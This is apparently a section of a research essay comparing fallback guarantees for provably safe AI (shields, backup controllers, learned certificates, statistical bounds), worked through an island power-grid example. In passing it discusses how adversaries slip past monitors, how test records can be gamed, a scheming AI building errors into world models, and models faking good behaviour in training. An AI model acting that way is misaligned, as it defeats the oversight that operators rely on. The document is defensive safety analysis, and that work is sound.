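In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) considers this the central difficulty. Only the user knows what they want, and they may not have thought it through. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a prover can't determine whether the answer should be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, because that depends on whether the user wants to keep one copy of the 2.

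Lahiri recommends testing specifications as well as programs. Evaluators collect examples of correct results and check that the specification accepts them, then alter the results and check that it rejects the altered versions. This method caught an error that human experts had missed. GPT-4 had written a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it.

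Another method asks the user about cases where the candidate programs disagree. A tool called TiCoder shows a small example, asks whether the result is right, and discards the programs that don't fit the answer. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, a few questions raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

Asking people questions can produce a specification when they can recognise the right answer. A hospital manager, for example, can say whether a robot should stop for a patient in a wheelchair. But more questions wouldn't produce a reliable specification for a DNA synthesiser, because nobody can tell whether an unfamiliar protein is harmful by looking at it.

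People may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Ammann's programme thesis treats this as a separate research problem and proposes that those affected have a say. It also calls for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. In her reply to critics, Ammann wanted AI to help experts write world models but not to take over the work, since a scheming AI could deliberately build a mistake into the model. Human attention therefore limits how fast the agenda can grow, even if proofs took no effort.

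### Which fallbacks need less

A commenter on Dickson's critique distinguished between protecting a program from the world and protecting the world from a program. Engineers can prove that no input makes their software misbehave. Proving that the software will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database is much harder, because the proof would have to describe every system the software might contact.

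Verified components mostly do the easier job, while a gatekeeper for a powerful AI has to do the harder one. The other fallbacks differ in how much they have to describe:

| Fallback | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Verified components | Formal, but only for the component | The hardware, the neighbouring software and whatever can reach the component |
| Learned certificates | As for full proof | As for full proof |
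| Shields | As for full proof | As for full proof |
| Backup controllers | Only that the backup can still reach a safe state | A sound model of the next few moments and of the backup |
| Bayesian limit on harm | A definition of harm | Many rival models, one of them true |
| Written rules for AI agents | Rules for particular actions | None in writing, but the authors have to foresee what each action can lead to |
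| Statistical bounds | A way to recognise failures, which can be a human judge | None, but the trials have to resemble real use |

Learned certificates and shields are good replacements for a missing prover, but they don't help if the world model is missing. If Dickson is right about a particular system, they fail along with the full proof. Statistical bounds and verified components hold up better, though they guarantee less.

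Backup controllers are in between. In the hospital, predicting people's movements gave a useful bound half a second ahead but not ten seconds ahead. A design that only has to check whether the robot can still stop can therefore use a much cruder model of people. Ammann uses this point to answer critics who object that nobody can formally define safety in general. But the approach works only where stopping, or something like it, is safe.

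### What would settle the question

The successful tests so far don't settle the dispute, because they didn't cover the disputed part. In DARPA's helicopter test, the attackers tried to get from one part of the onboard computer to another, so the result provides little evidence about models of flight. ARIA's current call for verified components excludes physical attacks.

A better test would use a physical machine, such as the hospital robot or a pumping station. Before the test, its designers would publish the world model, the specification, the proof and the claimed limit on the risk. Independent attackers using the best available AI would then try to make the machine cause harm. They could exploit any condition the designers say the world model covers, including blocked sensors, worn brakes and people behaving oddly.

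Testers couldn't confirm a very low failure rate this way, because that would take far too many trials, but they could learn a lot from the cause of each failure. If the attackers succeed while every written assumption holds, the proof, the tools or the specification contains a mistake. If they succeed by breaking an assumption, the world model was the weak point, as Dickson would expect. If they keep failing, Ammann's claim that a model can be sound without being exact gains the kind of support it now lacks.

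The designers should also record how they spent their time. If the proof took a week and the model took two years, better provers would hardly have helped. The designers could then repair the model and invite the attackers back. If the attackers broke far fewer assumptions from one round to the next, that would suggest engineers can learn to build sound models of such machines. If they broke as many each time, the designers would have little reason to trust their published limit.

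## What each agenda keeps under each fallback

Even when the world model is sound, people disagree about how much a guarantee short of proof is worth. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that happens to turn out safe from one in which humanity is extremely confident of safety, and they think only proofs can provide that confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues would also use weaker methods until stronger ones are ready.

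Neither view settles which fallback to choose, because a guarantee can be weak in one respect and strong in another. Four tests help to tell these respects apart:

- The adversary test asks whether the guarantee still holds when somebody more capable than its designers studies it and adapts.
- The outsider test asks whether a party who distrusts the developer can check it.
- The world test asks whether it covers effects on machines and people, or only what happens inside a computer.
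- The timing test asks whether people can have it before they need it.

### One grid under every fallback

Electricity grids show what is at stake. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) reports that Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is plentiful. AI could reduce this waste. But according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, grid operators are held back from adopting one promising AI method because it has no safety guarantees.

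Dalrymple's examples of grid specifications include a minimum voltage and a fixed number of minutes of backup power. Suppose an island requires ten minutes of backup. It has wind turbines, two 100-megawatt generators and a battery that can deliver up to 300 megawatts. An AI decides when to charge and discharge the battery, and it saves fuel by running the battery low. If a generator fails, the battery has to replace its output for the ten minutes that a 200-megawatt gas plant takes to start.

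The engineers' world model allows for one failed generator and for demand up to 60 megawatts above the forecast. The battery may therefore have to supply 160 megawatts for ten minutes, which takes just under 27 megawatt-hours. The specification requires the AI to keep at least 27 megawatt-hours in the battery at all times for such an emergency.

| Approach | What it guarantees on the island | What could still cause a power cut |
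|---|---|---|
| Full proof | The AI's controller leaves the reserve alone in every situation the model allows | Both generators fail at once |
| Verified components | Nobody without a valid key can send the battery a command over the network | The AI itself empties the battery |
| Learned certificate | The same as a full proof, for a small controller and the range of conditions that the solver checked | Conditions leave that range, or both generators fail |
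| Statistical bound | After 3,000 days without a power cut, the rate is at most one in 1,000 days, at 95% confidence | A combination of events that never came up in those 3,000 days |
| Bayesian limit on harm | With a chosen probability, the true risk of each command is below the calculated limit | The true theory isn't on the list, or a neural network misjudges the theories |
| Shield and backup controller | No command from the AI can use up the reserve, however large or hostile the AI is | Both generators fail, unless the backup can handle that too |
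| Dropping the agenda | Nothing about this grid; the operators rely on the AI's training and their own supervision | Any mistake that the supervisors don't catch in time |

If both generators fail, the battery may have to supply 260 megawatts, which would drain it in about six minutes, four minutes before the gas plant starts. A proof about the AI wouldn't help, because the model used in the proof excludes this case. Dalrymple argues against testing with a similar case, in which a cyberattack disables several substations that the testers never imagined failing together. The same objection applies equally to a proof if the modellers didn't imagine those failures either.

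Because the rule on this island concerns a single number, a shield protects the reserve as well as a full proof would, even if nobody understands the AI. In a national grid, voltages at thousands of points affect one another, and engineers may be unable to compute which commands are safe, so a proof or a certificate would add much more.

The statistical bound is far weaker. In Dalrymple's comparison, nuclear plants often have to keep the chance of a dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. To show this for the island by testing alone, the operators would need about 30,000 years without a failure. They could simulate those years, but then the result would depend on the simulator, and testing would lose its main advantage of not needing a world model.

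The test count also has to restart after each repair. Dalrymple describes engineers who find that an AI wrongly shuts down a power plant at times of high demand, so they forbid such shutdowns. The new rule could block a necessary emergency shutdown, and the earlier tests provide no evidence about whether it would.

A Bayesian limit can allow for a double failure before anybody has seen one. Suppose that under one theory, the chance that both generators fail on the same day is one in a million. Under another, both run the same faulty software, and the chance is one in 1,000. The cautious rule uses the higher figure until the faulty-software theory becomes implausible. Each uneventful day lowers the odds of that theory by 0.1%, so a hundredfold drop takes about 4,600 days, or more than 12 years. The island would be safer than under the engineers' model, but it would pay for larger reserves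 throughout.

### Adversaries, outsiders and customers

An adversary who can make 100 independent attempts to black out the island has a 63% chance of getting past a monitor at least once, even if it stops 99% of attempts. Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof is therefore strongest for systems that anyone can attack repeatedly over the internet, and weaker for an AI that its operators would switch off after the first failed attempt.

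A proof or a shield forces an adversary to attack the assumptions behind it, rather than try to make the AI drain the battery and disable both generators. A clean test record protects least, because the adversary can wait for a hot, windless evening that the tests didn't include.

If the island sells power to a neighbour that doesn't trust it, a proof or a learned certificate is the easiest guarantee for the neighbour to check, because the neighbour can run the checker itself. The neighbour still has to confirm that the proof is about the controller in use. If the design is secret, Ammann suggests drawing on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a valid proof exists without revealing its contents.

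Test results are easier to manipulate. A controller that causes a power cut once in 1,000 days has about a 5% chance of getting through a simulated 3,000-day test without one. If the company that built it secretly runs the test 20 times, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one result without a power cut to publish. Dalrymple's original programme thesis accepts some randomised calculations as certificates if their random numbers come from a public source and others can check the full record. To prevent this manipulation, the neighbour could demand the same for simulated tests, but the company would also have to commit to one version of the controller before the numbers come out. A guardrail that relies on a neural network's estimates is harder to check, because the neighbour would have to trust the network.

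The methods rank differently on the world test. A verified network link covers nothing outside the computers. Proofs, certificates and shields cover the physical effects that engineers put in the model, but people are harder to model. If the AI makes electricity cheap at midnight, thousands of drivers may start charging their cars at once and push demand more than 60 megawatts above the forecast. A trial on the real island includes those drivers without anyone having to model them, so it covers the most of the physical and social world, although it does worst against an adversary.

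Operators can use tests, simple shields and some verified network software today. Learned certificates are feasible for a controller as small as the island's. LawZero is still developing its guardrail, and a full proof for a national grid would need a world model that nobody has finished.

### Agenda by agenda

The table shows what each agenda could still achieve if it had to rely on a single fallback.

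| Fallback | Tegmark and Omohundro | Original Safeguarded AI | Bengio and colleagues | Seshia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified components | Secure laboratories, weapons and chips, but no general control of AI | A trustworthy checker and backup, with no guarantee about the main controller | A guardrail that attackers can't easily bypass | Proofs for the parts that have specifications |
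| Learned certificates | Proofs for small controllers only | Nearly the whole technical plan, for narrow tasks | Little, since the guardrail itself is far too large | One of the ways to train components that engineers can verify |
| Statistical bounds | Almost nothing | Evidence about the world model, but no certificate | A check on how accurate the risk estimates are | Evidence about parts that nobody can specify |
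| Model-based probability bounds | Something, if the bound itself has a proof | A guarantee that the programme accepts, even if it holds only with unlimited computation | Nearly the whole plan | A way to deal with uncertain surroundings |
| Shields, monitors and backups | Safe machines, if engineers prove the shield and its hardware | Safe operation without a proof about the main controller | A safe alternative when the guardrail blocks an action | The part of the programme that works at run time |
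| Dropping the agenda | Nothing | Modelling and proof tools that others can use | Nothing, unless somebody else builds the guardrail | The formal methods that engineers already use |

Tegmark and Omohundro's agenda loses the most, because its goal is certainty that an AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons, and no fallback provides that certainty.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for proof still leaves room for fallbacks. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. On the island, the property to prove is one of the whole system, including the shield. An unverified AI can propose to empty the battery, but engineers can easily prove that the reserve stays intact if the shield blocks every such command. Tegmark and Omohundro use the same idea in their "provable contracts", where secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification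 before a drone or a DNA synthesiser carries it out.

They don't insist on certainty either, since their list of open problems includes proofs that the probability of a bad outcome stays below a given limit. Their method therefore still works for particular machines, but it can't fulfill their larger promise, because a shield on one machine doesn't constrain an AI that somebody runs elsewhere without one.

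The original Safeguarded AI programme keeps most of its engineering and much less of its politics. Its technical aim was to produce, in at least one narrow domain, an AI controller that is more efficient and more robust than existing operations and has a quantitative safety guarantee. The programme was prepared to accept level 7 on the scale of verifiers, where estimates become exact only with unlimited computation. An island with a learned certificate and a backup controller would come close to meeting this aim without any advance in automated proving.

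It would also keep much of the expected saving. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that companies can reuse specifications and verification methods but have to pay for thorough tests of every new AI system, which tempts them to cut corners. Suppose it costs £200,000 to test each new version of the island's AI. A world model and a shield cost £2 million once, plus £10,000 per version to confirm that the new AI can't bypass the shield. The shield becomes cheaper in total at the eleventh version, which arrives in less than three years if the AI changes every three months. A shield may even spread its cost over more versions than a proof about the AI would, because engineers would have to redo that proof for each version.

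The political aim was to make it rational for rival powers to reach an agreement. Dalrymple and colleagues note that countries could ratify several nuclear treaties largely because each could verify what the others were doing. Dalrymple's programme planned to publish its modelling language and proof checker as open-source software, so that rivals could check certificates from each other's AI systems. Rivals could still check each other's learned certificates, but for test results and neural estimates they would mostly have to trust the other side's laboratory.

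The agreement also depends on how much the safe route is worth. Dalrymple thought that people expected it to take 30 years and yield 3% of unconstrained AI's value. A successful programme was supposed to change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. An agreement needs an expected yield of more than 5%, so if a fallback covered only four-fifths of the planned uses by value, the yield would fall to 4.8%, too low for an agreement. Dalrymple put the true yield after a successful programme at 20%, well above what an agreement needs. But governments act on what they believe, and a fallback that works only for small controllers might not change their expectations much.

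Bengio's Scientist AI agenda loses the least if provers stall, since it barely uses them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques by the conditions in which each might fail. They concluded that Scientist AI avoids several weaknesses that common training methods share, such as the risk that a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Its main problem is the "safety tax", which is what developers give up by choosing the safe option. They expect such a system to be much less capable than a conventionally trained model for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong incentive to use something else. They suggest public funding as a way around this. These judgements are theoretical, and nobody has yet trained a full Scientist AI that could confirm them.

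Bengio's approach lacks a guarantee that outsiders can check. A rival government could confirm that a guardrail exists but not that its estimates are right. An automated prover that arrived late would change little about that. It could help calculate an exact limit where engineers can list all the theories, as they might for the island's generators, but the guardrail is mainly for situations where nobody can list them.

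Seshia and colleagues keep nearly everything because their programme already combines proofs about components with checks at run time. For components without specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues describe the programme as using a tool that infers how to split up the system and what each part has to guarantee to the others. On the island, nobody can formally specify what it means for a neural network to understand the weather, but the proof about the grid needs only that the network's forecasts are never more than 60 megawatts too low. A monitor can check this while the system runs and start the gas plant early if the forecasts get worse.

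A stall would leave Seshia and colleagues roughly where they are, but their goal was more modest from the start.

### Layers that fail together

Every fallback leaves gaps, and combining two gives two layers of protection only if each can prevent the harm on its own. A verified network link and a shield usually don't meet this condition, because the shield is useless if the AI can send the battery commands by another route. If the link and the shield each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that the reserve is exposed is up to 2%. With two independent safeguards that are each sufficient, it would be 0.01%.

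Dalrymple and colleagues recommend redundancy, such as using several kinds of sensor to detect the same object, but they note that multiplying the failure rates together is valid only if the failures are independent. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they all fail in the same circumstances, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

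Most real combinations lie between these extremes. Suppose three layers each fail in 1% of dangerous situations. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together in one situation in a million. If half of each layer's failures instead came from an error in a world model that all three share, they would fail together in about 0.5% of dangerous situations, 5,000 times as often. A fourth layer based on the same model would hardly help, but a crude layer that fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons would cut the figure to 0.05%. Dung and Mai therefore advise researchers to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, often even over more reliable ones.

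Layers can also share a specification, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the island's specification covers the battery but not the transformers, and the AI saves fuel by running a transformer so hot that its insulation wears out. A proof, a certificate and a shield would all permit this, and a statistical test scored by the same specification would count each day of it as a success. An engineer inspecting the transformer could notice the damage, because she would not be using that specification. Dung and Mai warn in a footnote that a mathematically guaranteed system can still cause a catastrophe if the formal definition of safety is too narrow.

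A shared specification can even make a backup harmful. Suppose the island's rules forbid the controller from ever disconnecting a customer. If both generators fail, a backup that follows this rule keeps everyone connected for six minutes, and then the whole island loses power. A backup whose goal was instead to save as much of the grid as possible would immediately disconnect customers using 100 megawatts. That would reduce the shortfall to 160 megawatts, so the battery would last until the gas plant starts.

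The operators could therefore have different people write the backup's specification without seeing the original. Their monitor should also check the assumption that only one generator fails at a time. If it checks only the battery level, it may react too late for the backup to help much.

### What a late prover could still use

If provers mature only after the island's AI is in service, much of the earlier work keeps its value. The requirement that 27 megawatt-hours stay in the battery is the same whether a shield enforces it, testers score the AI against it or a prover shows that it is met. The world model, the proof checker and the tools people use to review specifications also remain useful. Dalrymple told ARIA that proof tools built now will become more valuable as AI models get better at using them.

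Other work doesn't carry over. A record of 3,000 days without a power cut is evidence only about the version that ran on those days. If the operators chose a large neural controller because it performed well in tests, they may have to replace it with one small enough to verify.

If provers never mature, the specification and the world model are still worth having, since shields and certificates need them. Software for storing and merging enormous proofs would be much less useful. A funder who thinks a permanent stall is likely should spend more on models and specifications than on proof libraries.

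Systems already in use can be hard to refit. *ARIA SAGEflex* predicts that the British grid will take on millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. If each device obeys the AI directly, adding a proof-checking gatekeeper later means changing every device. At £50 per technician's visit, changing a million devices would cost £50 million. If all commands pass through a few control points from the start, operators only have to install the gatekeeper at those points.

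Old software often has no written specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI infer the software's purpose from its code, refine the specification with the people concerned, and write a verified replacement. But the AI might mistake a bug for a requirement. If the old battery software treats a missing sensor reading as a full battery, the specification might require the same behavior, and the replacement would then be proved correct with the bug included.

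Some failures can't be undone by a later proof. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights leaked within a week and then spread over BitTorrent. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal caused at least eight deaths, but the power returned and engineers could still make the grid safer. So while proofs remain scarce, there is a good case for using them first to protect model weights and DNA synthesisers, where a single failure can be permanent, and for running the grid with shields and backups until provers are capable enough.
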